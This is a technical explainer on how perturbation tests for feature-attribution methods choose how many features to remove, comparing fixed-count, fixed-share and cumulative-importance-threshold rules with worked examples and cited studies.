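# How many features to perturb in explanation benchmarks: fixed counts and cumulative-importance thresholds

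## How perturbation tests score an explanation

A perturbation test checks an explanation of a machine-learning model's output by removing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. A large change counts in the explanation's favour because it suggests that the model relied on those parts. Researchers apply these tests to image and text classifiers, models of tabular data and large language models. Benchmarks use different rules for how many parts to remove, and the choice of rule can change which explanations score best.

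The features of an input are its removable parts, such as the words of a text, the pixels of an image, the time points of a signal, the columns of a table or the edges of a graph. An attribution is a list of scores, one for each feature of a single input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a vector that divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the features. An explainer is a method that produces attributions. LIME is an explainer that fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on many altered copies of the input. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over combinations of the other features, and integrated gradients sums the model's gradients along a path from a blank reference input to the real one.

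Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order of features). Evaluators usually have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they test explanations against the model itself. They want to establish faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness sometimes matters legally, because a US lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and an unfaithful explanation of a credit model would supply the wrong ones.

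### A test from start to finish

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the ten-word review "The plot drags but the acting is truly wonderful throughout" and gives it a 0.90 probability of being positive. An explainer returns the following scores (all numbers in this example are invented).

| The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | truly | wonderful | throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
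| 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Words with scores above zero pushed the classifier towards "positive", and words with scores below zero pushed it away. The scores add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.90 and the 0.50 that the classifier gives when every word is replaced with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Integrated gradients guarantees that the scores add up to this difference, but some other explainers don't.

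The evaluator ranks the words from the highest score to the lowest and chooses a budget, meaning the number of features to remove or keep. With a budget of two, the selected set S consists of "wonderful" and "truly". For a deletion test the evaluator masks those two words, runs the classifier on the rest and computes

deletion score = f(x) − f(x without S),

where f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input x. If the probability falls to 0.55, the deletion score is 0.35, and higher is better. For a retention test the evaluator masks the other eight words instead and computes

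retention score = f(x) − f(S alone).

A lower retention score is better, because the selected words should support the prediction on their own. With only "truly wonderful" left, the classifier might well return 0.93, which is higher than for the full review because "drags" is gone. The retention score would then be −0.03. A negative deletion score would be more surprising, because it would mean that removing the words that supposedly supported the prediction had increased the model's confidence.

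Both formulas appear in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text models, which calls them comprehensiveness (deletion) and sufficiency (retention). The evaluator records the probability of "positive" even if masking changes the classifier's prediction to "negative". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a coarser measure that counts only whether the predicted class changes. The deletion above would score zero, because at 0.55 the prediction is still "positive". For probability-based scores, *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that when a model is extremely confident on all inputs, removing even important features barely changes the output. The score is then of little use for judging the explanation.

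Deletion and retention are not two readings of one quantity. Take a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either of which is enough to convince the classifier. An explanation that names only "superb" does well on retention, because that word alone keeps the output high. It does badly on deletion, because "wonderful" is still there when "superb" goes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can put a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders, and something similar shows up in practice. For a classifier of movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues obtained these scores, averaged over several budgets:

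| Source of the scores | Deletion (higher is better) | Retention (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Gradients score slightly better than attention weights on deletion and slightly worse on retention. Readers need the row of random scores to interpret the others. Removing words at random already yields a deletion score of 0.058, which makes a score of 0.129 less impressive.

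### The order of the scores and their size

The deletion test above removes the most important features first. An evaluator can also remove the least important features first, in which case a good explanation should leave the output nearly unchanged until many features are gone. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) run both orders in *AIM*. If an explanation is faithful, they expect the output to drop more when the most important features go first. They also check the test itself with random scores, which should produce no gap between the two orders on average.

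*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that inserting the k most important of d features into a blank input is the same as removing the d − k least important ones. Retaining only "truly wonderful", for example, is the same as masking the eight lowest-scored words. This is true only if both procedures fill the gaps in the same way, and in image work they often do not. A common insertion test starts from a blurred image, while the corresponding deletion test paints regions black.

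When some scores are negative, the ranking depends on whether features are sorted by signed score or by absolute size. *Tracing the Evidence*, a 2026 paper that perturbs parts of both the image and the question in models that take both as input, uses absolute size. In the example, this moves "drags" from last place to second. Masking "wonderful" and "drags" together might leave the probability at 0.76, which would give the same attribution a deletion score of 0.14 instead of the 0.35 it got under the signed ranking.

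Once the ranking and the budget are set, the sizes of the scores don't affect the result of either formula. An explainer that gave "wonderful" 0.11 and "truly" 0.10 would get the same result as one that gave them 0.30 and 0.10, provided they stayed in the top two places. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, showed this with a heat map of the attribution scores for a bird photograph. They rescaled the scores without changing their order, producing maps that ranged from diffuse (the total spread over many regions) to concentrated (most of it on a few). These maps would look quite different to a viewer, but their deletion and insertion scores were identical.

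Other measures do use the sizes of the scores. Faithfulness correlation, for example, removes many random sets of features and correlates the actual drop in output with the sum of the removed scores. In the example, the scores of "wonderful" and "truly" sum to 0.40, and removing both words lowers the output by 0.35, which is a fairly good match. An ordinary deletion test can also use the sizes if the evaluator lets the scores determine how many features to remove.

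### Replacement values and unfamiliar inputs

Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so in practice evaluators remove a feature by replacing it with something meant to carry no information. For images, they use black or average-coloured patches, blurring, or inpainting, which fills the gap from its surroundings. For tables, they commonly use the column mean. For text, they may insert a mask or padding token, set the word's internal vector to zero, or delete the word and close the gap. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead blocks the model's attention to the word, so that the positions of the remaining words do not shift.

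The choice of replacement value can change which explainer scores best. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three explainers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using a measure where lower is better and two common replacements. With random noise, the saliency method (plain gradients) came first with 20.23 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came last with 25.19. With blurring, LRP came first with 19.31 and saliency scored 22.96. Hsieh and colleagues found much the same across six kinds of image, audio and brain-signal features. They compared zeros, interpolation from neighbouring values, and values from an adversarial copy of the input, which is altered to mislead the model. No explainer ranked as the most faithful under all three replacements for any of the six kinds of features.

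Setting pixels to zero changes nothing in an image region that is already black, but creates an artificial hole in a bright one. Interpolation looks more natural but can restore some of the information the evaluator meant to remove. At a minimum, comparisons between explainers should therefore use the same replacements, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends.

A deeper problem is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a classifier trained on the sentiment of single words. If an explanation is tested by masking the word, the result depends on the classifier's output for a bare mask token. Because that token never occurred in training, the output depends largely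 on the model's starting weights and training settings.

Researchers disagree about why unfamiliar inputs are a problem for these tests. The usual complaint, which Hooker and colleagues made in 2019, is that one cannot tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the input looked odd. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is clear for a given trained model, since the evaluator replaced the features and the output changed. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, while the model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs reflects accidents of training. Their diagnosis seems more precise, although either problem makes a large drop harder to interpret.

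Their experiments suggest that the effect is large. They removed the same random words from film-review sentences in different ways and measured the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model. Replacing the words with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with mask tokens. They then trained models on partly masked texts as well as whole ones, so that masked inputs resembled the training data. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points. Deletion scores also fell after retraining. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best word sets found by random search scored 55.78 points on the ordinary model and 31.62 on the retrained one. Retraining produces a different model, so the 24-point gap does not measure the artefact exactly, but it is hard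 to believe that the original score reflected only the importance of the words.

The problem grows with the amount removed. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) black out irrelevant patches of a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". The label flips to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. The errors lean towards one class, and in their experience the severity of this bias correlates strongly with the fraction of features removed. In the bird-photograph study, masking 40% of an image was enough to move the network's internal representation of it far from those of normal images. Retention tests with small budgets are especially vulnerable, since keeping two words out of ten means masking the other eight.

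### The budget as a choice of its own

The review's deletion score depends on the budget, even when the explainer, signed ranking and mask token stay the same. Masking one word might lower the probability to 0.68, two words to 0.55 and five words to 0.22, because by then the words of praise are masked and "drags" remains. Masking all ten brings it back up to 0.50. The corresponding deletion scores are 0.22, 0.35, 0.68 and 0.40, and the attribution alone does not determine which one to use. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that turning continuous scores into a selected set requires choosing a threshold. The catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the amount removed separately from the order of removal and the measure of change.

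An explainer's scores can also change the perturbation budget unnoticed. In some "soft" tests, each word is kept with a probability equal to its score, from 0 to 1. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, observe that an explainer with higher average scores therefore keeps more of the text. On a ten-word review, an average of 0.6 keeps six words in expectation and an average of 0.2 keeps two, so the explainer with the higher average may do better on retention simply because the model sees more of the review. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each attribution's scores to whatever power brings their average to a common target before comparing attributions.

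In ordinary tests, where each feature either stays or goes, evaluators set the budget in one of five main ways:

- The fixed-count rule selects the k highest-scored features, with the same k for every explanation.
- The fixed-share rule selects the same percentage of the features of every input.
- A cumulative-importance threshold, which Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, set beside the fixed-count rule, selects the fewest top-scored features whose scores add up to at least a share τ of the total.
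- A response-based rule removes features in order until the model's prediction changes, and the number removed becomes the result.
- Averaging over many budgets replaces the single number with a perturbation curve, the output plotted against the amount removed, and summarises the curve, often by an area.

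## Removing a fixed number or share of features

The simplest rules fix the number or percentage of features to remove in advance. For the fixed-count rule, Conti and colleagues write the selected set as {π(1), …, π(k)}, where π(1) is the highest-scored feature and π(2) the next. For the fixed-share rule, k is the chosen percentage of the input's d features, rounded to a whole number. For a table with 20 columns, k = 4 and a 20% share both select four features. The rules differ only when inputs differ in size, as texts and graphs nearly always do.

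### From scores to a selected set

The choice between signed scores and absolute sizes matters most when evaluators compare different explainers. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that some explainers assign both positive and negative scores, while others assign only non-negative ones. In the ten-word film review used earlier, an explainer of the second kind might give "drags" a score of 0.12 instead of −0.12. Sorting features by signed score would then give the two explainers different deletion scores for much the same finding.

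Sorting by absolute size avoids this problem. Sarpong and Commey describe the standard test as sorting this way, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) also ranks words by absolute value. But the effects of removing supporting and opposing words partly cancel out, as the earlier example showed.

Ties are a smaller problem, but they can affect which words the evaluator removes. Three words in the review ("The", "plot" and "the") have a score of exactly zero. With signed scores and k = 7, the evaluator removes the six words with positive scores and one of these three, but the attribution doesn't determine which one. Sorting code often breaks the tie by the order of the words in the text.

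*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) instead uses a cutoff score and puts every feature at or below it in the bottom group. Tied features always stay together, but the group's share of the features can differ from the target. For example, if an evaluator wants to remove 70% of the review's ten words, a cutoff of zero removes only six.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding informative features in DNA and RNA sequences, discards all zero-importance features together, because picking some of them "would present an arbitrary choice as a ranking". The tool selects features for a model and does not test explanations, but the same problem can arise in benchmarks that remove a fixed number or share of features. If an explainer gives non-zero scores to only four features and the benchmark removes ten, the other six are chosen arbitrarily, and the result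 depends partly on them.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one feature. In *c-Eval*, a measure of explanation quality for image classifiers, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) compare explainers that score single pixels with explainers that score whole regions. For large photographs, they divide each image into segments, add up the pixel scores in each segment and select the segments with the highest sums. Summing favours large segments. A segment of 100 pixels scoring 0.01 each has a sum of 1.0 and ranks above a segment of 20 pixels scoring 0.04 each, which has a sum of 0.8, whereas averaging would rank the smaller segment first.

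*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for models that classify the nodes of a graph. When an explainer scores nodes, the benchmark gives each edge the average score of the two nodes it connects. It also distinguishes directed from undirected counting, since a two-way connection may count as two edges or as one.

In text, the units can be single tokens (words or pieces of words) or longer spans. Removing the top k spans deletes more text than removing the top k tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* corrects for this by counting the distinct tokens in each input's top k spans and selecting enough single-token explanations to remove the same number. Its random control also removes the same number of tokens on average.

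Some evaluators require the selected words to be adjacent. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) test both the K highest-scored words and the run of K consecutive words with the highest total score. With K = 3, the highest-scored words in the example review are "wonderful", "truly" and "acting", while the highest-scored run is "truly wonderful throughout".

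### Why rescaling the scores changes nothing

Both rules use only the order of the scores, as the rescaled heat maps of the bird photograph showed. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores therefore leaves the selected set unchanged for every k and every percentage.

Cubing the review's scores, for example, raises "wonderful" from 58% to 96% of the positive total. A reader would conclude from the original scores that several words contributed, and from the cubed scores that one word contributed nearly everything. But the two attributions get identical deletion and retention scores at every budget.

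When evaluators sort features by absolute score, the condition is slightly stricter because the order of the absolute values must stay the same. Cubing the scores preserves that order, but adding 0.2 to every score does not. The addition changes the score of "drags" from −0.12 to 0.08, and "drags" drops from second place to last.

Unlike a fixed number or share, a cutoff on the raw scores makes the size of the explanation depend on the explainer, which is why Amara and colleagues reject it. Suppose an evaluator keeps every edge of a graph with a score above 0.5. If an explainer's scores run from 0 to 0.4, the evaluator would keep nothing, even though doubling the scores would not change the edges' ranking or relative importance.

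### Short and long inputs

The same k can be most of one input and almost nothing of another. Chrysostomou and Aletras report average lengths for four text datasets, which give the following budgets:

| Dataset | Average words | Share removed with k = 10 | Words removed with a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 18 | 56% | 4 |
| AG (news articles) | 36 | 28% | 7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 305 | 3% | 61 |
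| Evidence Inference (medical abstracts) | 363 | 3% | 73 |

Removing many words from a short text makes explainers hard to tell apart. Two random rankings of the words in an 18-word review share at least two of their top ten words, and 5.6 on average, so even unrelated explanations remove much of the same text. On a 305-word passage, the average overlap is 0.3 words. Removing ten words at random also deletes more than half of the review, which leaves a good explainer less room to do better than random removal. If a text has ten words or fewer, k = 10 removes all of it and every explainer gets the same score.

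The fixed-share rule keeps the proportion constant, but an explanation of 4 words is very different from one of 61. Chrysostomou and Aletras preset the share at 20% for three of the datasets and at 10% for the medical abstracts, where 10% is about 36 words.

A share can also be too small for a short text. With a 20% budget, their method selected only "incredibly" from the sentence "It's just incredibly dull". At 40%, it selected "incredibly dull", which is much closer to a reason for calling the review negative.

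### How benchmarks choose the number

Amara and colleagues give the most explicit argument for a fixed count. Explainers for graphs return explanations of different sizes by default, and the team considered three ways to reduce them. Their "sparsity" strategy removes a fixed share of edges, so a sparsity of 70% removes at least 70% of them. "Threshold" applies a cutoff to the raw scores, unlike a cumulative-importance threshold, which adds the scores up. "Topk" keeps the k highest-scored edges. The team chose topk because only it caps the number of edges regardless of the graph and the explainer.

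This matters because their graphs differ greatly in size. The smallest of their ten public datasets, a network of university web pages, has 295 edges, and the largest, a network of Wikipedia pages, has 217,073. Keeping 30% would leave about 89 edges in the first and 65,000 in the second. The numbers are smaller for explainers that score only the neighbourhood of the node being explained, but the difference in scale remains.

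They are less precise about k. They concede that there is no "good" size for an explanation, and call 10 edges "a decent size", large enough to be interesting and small enough for people to understand. They tested 1 to 100 edges, but their overall ranking of twelve explainers, which puts the gradient-based saliency method first, uses 10. They had a firmer basis on their synthetic graphs, where they knew the pattern that determined each node's label and gave every explanation as many edges as the pattern had.

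Vu and colleagues argue for comparing explanations of equal size because their measure can reward larger ones. They hold the features named in an explanation constant and look for the smallest change to the rest of the input that alters the prediction, with a larger minimum counting as better. Each feature added to the explanation leaves fewer features free to change, so the minimum can only stay the same or rise. An explainer that named the whole image would get an infinite score.

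They therefore compare only explanations of similar size, and in most experiments they use 10% of the features. For the large photographs, the selected segments cover roughly 20% of the image. In one of their examples, a LIME explanation covering about 10% of a dog photograph scored 0.6297, and an arbitrary square of the same size in the centre scored 0.6154. The gap is so narrow that a somewhat larger square might well have scored higher than the explanation. The argument for comparing equal sizes is convincing, but it would support 5% or 30% just as well as 10%.

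DeYoung and colleagues base the number of tokens to remove on human annotations. The datasets in ERASER come with rationales, which are passages that human annotators marked as supporting the right answer. For each dataset d, they set k_d to the average rationale length and ask how much the prediction changes if they remove "a number of tokens equal to what humans use". By this wording, the count is fixed within each dataset but varies between datasets. Their published comparison of explainers instead averages over five percentages.

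The length of human rationales is not fully objective because it depends on the instructions to the annotators. In the validation set of film reviews, the original rationales cover 7.45% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues asked annotators to mark all the supporting evidence in a subset of reviews, the share rose to 19.10%. For a review of average length (774 tokens), this would raise the number of tokens removed from about 58 to about 148, even with the same classifier and explainer. For medical articles, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%.

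There is also little reason to expect a model to need as many words as a person does. DeYoung and colleagues stress in the same paper that agreement with human rationales does not establish what the model relied on, but their rule for choosing k makes the test of faithfulness depend on human rationales.

More recent work has not converged on a number:

- *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) evaluates the five highest-scored words, because its reference explanations typically have four or five.
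- *Smaller is Better* (2025), on AI systems in vehicles, also sets k = 5, but removes that many features at each step and tracks the model's accuracy.
- *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) keeps 20% of the tokens for one of its measures and uses several percentages for deletion and retention.
- *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) compares graph explainers at several sparsity levels and reports the average.

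### Arguments for and against a preset size

The best argument for removing a preset number or share of features is that explainers could otherwise score higher by selecting more features. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* notes that deletion scores naturally rise with the share of words removed. This is only a tendency, since a score can fall again once the removed words include some that opposed the prediction.

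*From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) compares explainers without fixing the size of their explanations. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, GNNExplainer selected 18 nodes on average, while the paper's own method, GSPELL, selected two. GNNExplainer often had the highest fidelity (the graph literature's term for deletion and retention scores), but a random baseline did about as well. Selecting most of a node's neighbourhood keeps nearly everything the model originally used, so a high score is weak evidence that the explainer found the important nodes.

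Chrysostomou and Aletras call a single length for all inputs ad hoc and propose choosing a length for each input. But even they use the preset length as an upper limit, to keep their comparison fair.

Readability is a weaker argument for a fixed limit. Subhash and colleagues treat compactness, the mental effort an explanation demands, as a separate property from faithfulness and say that the two often conflict. Readers also differ in how much they can handle. In their examples, a loan applicant needs a short list without false leads, while a scientist studying protein interactions may accept a longer one and remove the errors. A limit of ten edges may therefore suit one audience, but that doesn't mean a model's decision depended on ten edges or fewer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) handles this better by reporting the compactness of graph explanations as a separate measure.

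The main problem with a preset size is that inputs differ in how many features matter. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of words, and an explainer reports those contributions exactly. In one review a single word contributes 0.40, and in another eight words contribute 0.05 each. If two words are removed (k = 2), the deletion score is 0.40 for the first review and 0.10 for the second, although both explanations are perfect.

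Comparing explainers on the same reviews helps only partly. On the first review, an explainer that wrongly ranks the decisive word second scores the same as one that ranks it first. On the second, removing any two of the eight words gives 0.10, so an explainer that finds only two of them gets the highest possible score.

A ranking also forces the selected sets to nest, because the top two features always include the top one, but the best sets of different sizes may not nest. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.70 probability of being positive given only "enjoyable", 0.80 given only "not bad", and less than 0.70 given any other single word or pair. The best single word to keep is "enjoyable", but the best pair is "not bad", so no attribution can be best at both k = 1 and k = 2. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) argues that giving a single attribution for an input implicitly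 assumes that one order works for every size, and that without this assumption one would have to report a different attribution for each k. The choice of k can therefore favour one explainer over another even when both reveal something true about the model.

Finally, a benchmark that uses only the order of features cannot detect exaggerated attributions. If "wonderful" accounts for half of a prediction, an attribution that gives it 96% of the credit scores the same as one that gives it 50%, if both rank the features in the same order. This is a serious limitation when people read explanations as percentages or bar charts.

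When a metric depends only on the order of the scores, this comes from selecting features by rank, not from fixing their number. Faithfulness correlation, as Shanklin and colleagues define it, also removes a fixed number n of features each time, but its result depends on the sums of their scores and not only on the order. Doubling all scores or adding a constant c to each leaves the correlation unchanged, since adding c raises every sum by the same n × c. Cubing the scores keeps their order but generally changes the correlation.

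## Removing features until they hold a set share of the importance

A cumulative-importance threshold uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so it selects few features when the importance is concentrated and many when it is spread out.

Conti and colleagues state the rule for scores α₁, …, α_d that are non-negative and add up to 1. The number of selected features is

k* = min{k : α_π(1) + α_π(2) + … + α_π(k) ≥ τ},

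where π(1) is again the highest-scored feature and τ is the required share of the total. If the scores add up to something other than 1, the evaluator divides each of them by the total, so doubling every score changes nothing.

In the ten-word review, the positive scores add up to 0.52 (leaving "drags" aside for now). "Wonderful" accounts for 58% of this, "wonderful" and "truly" together for 77%, and those two plus "acting" for 88%. With τ = 0.8, the rule selects these three words. Cubing the scores made no difference under the fixed-count rule, but here it raises the share of "wonderful" to 96%, so the rule selects only that word.

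Conti and colleagues adopt the rule because it doesn't require guessing how many features matter or knowing the explainer's scale. It still requires a value for τ, and they don't claim that their choice of 0.8 is optimal. They call the rule a sufficiency constraint, but it constrains only the importance scores. If an explainer is wrong about the model, the features that hold 80% of the importance may have little effect on the output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which applies a 90% threshold to the internal components of language models, therefore separately measures the share of a prediction that the selected components account for.

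### How concentration sets the number

If all d features have the same score, the rule selects τd of them, rounded up. If each score is r times the one before it, the top k features of a long list hold a share of 1 − r^k, so k is the smallest whole number that is at least ln(1 − τ)/ln r. For an input with 100 features, this gives the following budgets:

| Pattern of scores | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.95 |
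|---|---|---|---|
| Each score is half the one before | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Each score is 10% below the one before | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| All scores are equal | 80 | 90 | 95 |

The number of features selected depends on input length only for some of these patterns. When scores halve at each rank, τ = 0.9 selects four features out of 20 and also four out of 1,000, much like a fixed count. When all scores are equal, it selects 90% of the features, whatever the input length, like a fixed share.

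A cumulative-importance threshold deals with the main problem of a preset size, at least when the explainer is right. In the earlier example of two perfectly explained reviews, removing two words from each gave deletion scores of 0.40 and 0.10. With τ = 0.8, the evaluator removes the one decisive word from the first review and seven of the eight equally important words from the second, and the scores are 0.40 and 0.35. For a model that adds up feature contributions, an exact attribution with no negative scores always gets a deletion score of at least τ times the sum of those contributions.

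### Negative scores

The formula assumes non-negative scores, but many explainers return negative ones. Suppose three features have scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and τ is 0.8. If the evaluator takes absolute values, as Conti and colleagues suggest, the total is 1.0 and the rule selects the first two features. If the evaluator counts only positive scores, the total is 0.6 and the rule selects only the first feature, which accounts for 83% of that total.

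The difference can decide the result of a deletion test. For example, if two features in an additive model contribute 0.5 and −0.4 to the output, removing the first lowers the output by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by only 0.1.

A third option is to divide by the net total, which is 0.2 in this example. The first feature then holds 250% of the total, so the running sum is no longer a share in the ordinary sense. If the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, the net total is zero and the shares can't be computed. The net total does have a clear meaning for integrated gradients, where it equals the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the blank one.

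*Through the Looking Glass* compares all three totals on the same predictions and attributions. Reaching 90% of the net total takes tens of components. Reaching 90% of the positive total takes a quarter of the model's components, and reaching 90% of the absolute total takes half, or tens of thousands.

The reason is that positive and negative contributions largely cancel. In the median case for that model, the opposing contributions are 20 times as large as the net total, so each unit of net contribution comes from 21 units in favour of the prediction and 20 against, or 41 in absolute terms. The three targets are then 0.9, 18.9 and 36.9 units. The median ratio across the 18 models in the study is lower, at seven, but the targets are still far apart.

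For a deletion test on one predicted class, the positive total seems the most natural choice because it covers the features that supposedly supported the prediction and keeps the running share between 0 and 1. Absolute values suit a broader question, such as which features the model responded to at all. A benchmark that reports τ = 0.9 without naming the total leaves it largely unclear how many features it removes.

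### Many small scores

Even when all scores are positive, most of the features removed can be ones with tiny scores. Suppose an explainer scores an image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), giving 500 pixels a score of 1 and every other pixel a score of 0.01. The 49,676 low-scoring pixels have a combined score of 496.76, almost half of the total of 996.76. To reach 80% of the total, the evaluator needs all 500 high-scoring pixels and 29,741 of the low-scoring ones. The rule therefore selects 30,241 pixels, or 60% of the image, although most people would say that the explanation picks out 500.

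The result is also very sensitive to τ. At τ = 0.5, the rule selects 499 pixels, all of them bright. Above roughly 0.502, each percentage point adds about 1,000 faint pixels, and the evaluator has to choose arbitrarily among thousands of tied pixels.

Preprocessing matters just as much. Software that displays heat maps often rescales them to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range. In this image, that turns all the faint scores into zeros, so τ = 0.8 selects 400 pixels instead of 30,241. The fixed-count rule would be unaffected. Taking absolute values can make the tail heavier, because small positive and negative errors then add up instead of canceling out.

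Such tails also occur in practice. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removes 100 learned features from each layer of a language model and checks their share of the layer's absolute attribution. In most layers they hold between 75% and 85%, and the next 100 features typically add only 5 to 10 percentage points. A 90% threshold would need more than 100 features in those layers, and more than 200 in some. In the earliest layer, the top 100 hold only about 30%. The paper keeps the fixed count and uses the cumulative share as a check on it. This seems a sensible way to get some of the benefit of the cumulative rule without letting the tail determine how many features are removed.

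An evaluator who prefers the cumulative rule could cap the number of selected features. For diffuse attributions, though, the cap would determine how many features are removed, so the rule would again be a fixed count or share. Without a cap, the rule could remove 60% of an image, which would probably produce an unfamiliar input and make a large drop hard to interpret.

### Whether the number stays the same between runs

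LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, so two runs on the same input can return different scores. The selected features can therefore change between runs under either a fixed count or a cumulative threshold, but their number can change only under the threshold.

Conti and colleagues give a condition under which the number should rarely change. Let μ₁ > μ₂ > … > μ_d be the average scores over many runs, and let k† be the number of features that the rule selects from these averages. They assume a margin δ > 0 on both sides of the threshold:

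μ₁ + … + μ_k† ≥ τ + δ and μ₁ + … + μ_(k†−1) ≤ τ − δ.

The result requires the sum of the top k† scores to be well above the threshold and the sum of the top k† − 1 scores to be well below it. If the variances of the top k† scores add up to at most εδ²/2, a run selects exactly k† features with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its average, to both sums.

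Suppose the average scores are 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. With τ = 0.8, the rule selects two features, because the running sums are 0.50 and 0.85. The margin is 0.05, so a 90% guarantee requires the two variances to add up to no more than 0.000125. If the variances are equal, each score can have a standard deviation of about 0.008. Lowering τ to 0.7 selects the same two features with a margin of 0.15 and allows a standard deviation three times as large. Chebyshev's inequality gives a conservative bound, so the number of selected features may be stable in practice even when the scores vary more than this.

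The margin is at most half the score of the last selected feature, since that feature must raise the running sum from τ − δ to τ + δ. With 100 nearly equal scores of about 0.01, the margin is at most about 0.005. The number of selected features is therefore hardest to keep stable for diffuse attributions. Rounding alone can change it. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 eight times gives slightly less than 0.8, so with τ = 0.8 a program may select nine of ten equal features instead of the correct eight.

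In their proof, Conti and colleagues assume that the scores vary independently and that they add up to 1 in every run. The variance of a sum of independent scores is the sum of their variances. A total that is always 1 has zero variance, so each score must have zero variance too. The result as stated therefore covers only explainers that return the same scores in every run.

Most of the argument holds without independence. Chebyshev's inequality needs only the variances of the two running sums, so the condition can require each of those variances to be at most εδ²/2. This also describes real explainers better, because importance may shift between two correlated features from run to run while their sum barely changes. Adding up their individual variances would then greatly overstate the instability.

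The proof has another gap. It adds the scores in the order of their averages, but the rule re-sorts them in each run. Suppose the averages are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22, and τ is 0.45. The rule selects two features from the averages, with a margin of 0.05. Suppose one run then returns 0.36, 0.46 and 0.18. In the original order, the first two running sums are 0.36 and 0.82. Both are within 0.05 of the running sums of the averages (0.40 and 0.78), so according to the proof, the rule should still select two features. But the rule sorts 0.46 first and stops after one feature, because 0.46 already exceeds τ.

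A correct version therefore also needs a stable order. The order is stable enough if the top k† − 1 features of the average attribution stay ahead of all the others. Conti and colleagues bound the chance that two features swap places by comparing their variances with the squared gap between their averages. They use this bound to keep selected features ahead of unselected ones, but in the example the swap happened inside the selected set. Without independence, the bound for a pair becomes Var(α_i − α_j)/(μ_i − μ_j)². The chance that k changes is at most the sum of these bounds over all pairs of a top k† − 1 feature and one of the others, plus ε for the running sums.

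Their experiments, which used τ = 0.8 on four tabular datasets, give some idea of how often the selected set changes in practice. They ran LIME and SHAP repeatedly on 50 inputs from each dataset and checked whether every run selected the same set as the average attribution:

| Dataset | LIME: inputs with the same set in every run | SHAP: inputs with the same set in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
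| Heart disease | 11 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Mobile phones | 0 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Customer churn | 5 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

For five of the mobile-phone inputs, no LIME run reproduced the set. These figures combine changes in the number of features with changes in which features were selected, so they don't isolate the effect of the threshold. They also don't measure faithfulness, since an explainer can return the same wrong answer every time.

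### Percentiles and cutoffs on single scores

Several other rules look like cumulative thresholds but never add up the scores. The DFKI catalogue lists five works as choosing the amount to remove with "a threshold over cumulative importance scores", but none of them uses a share of total importance. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), the review behind the catalogue, sorts 362 publications into 41 groups of metrics, so some loose descriptions are to be expected.

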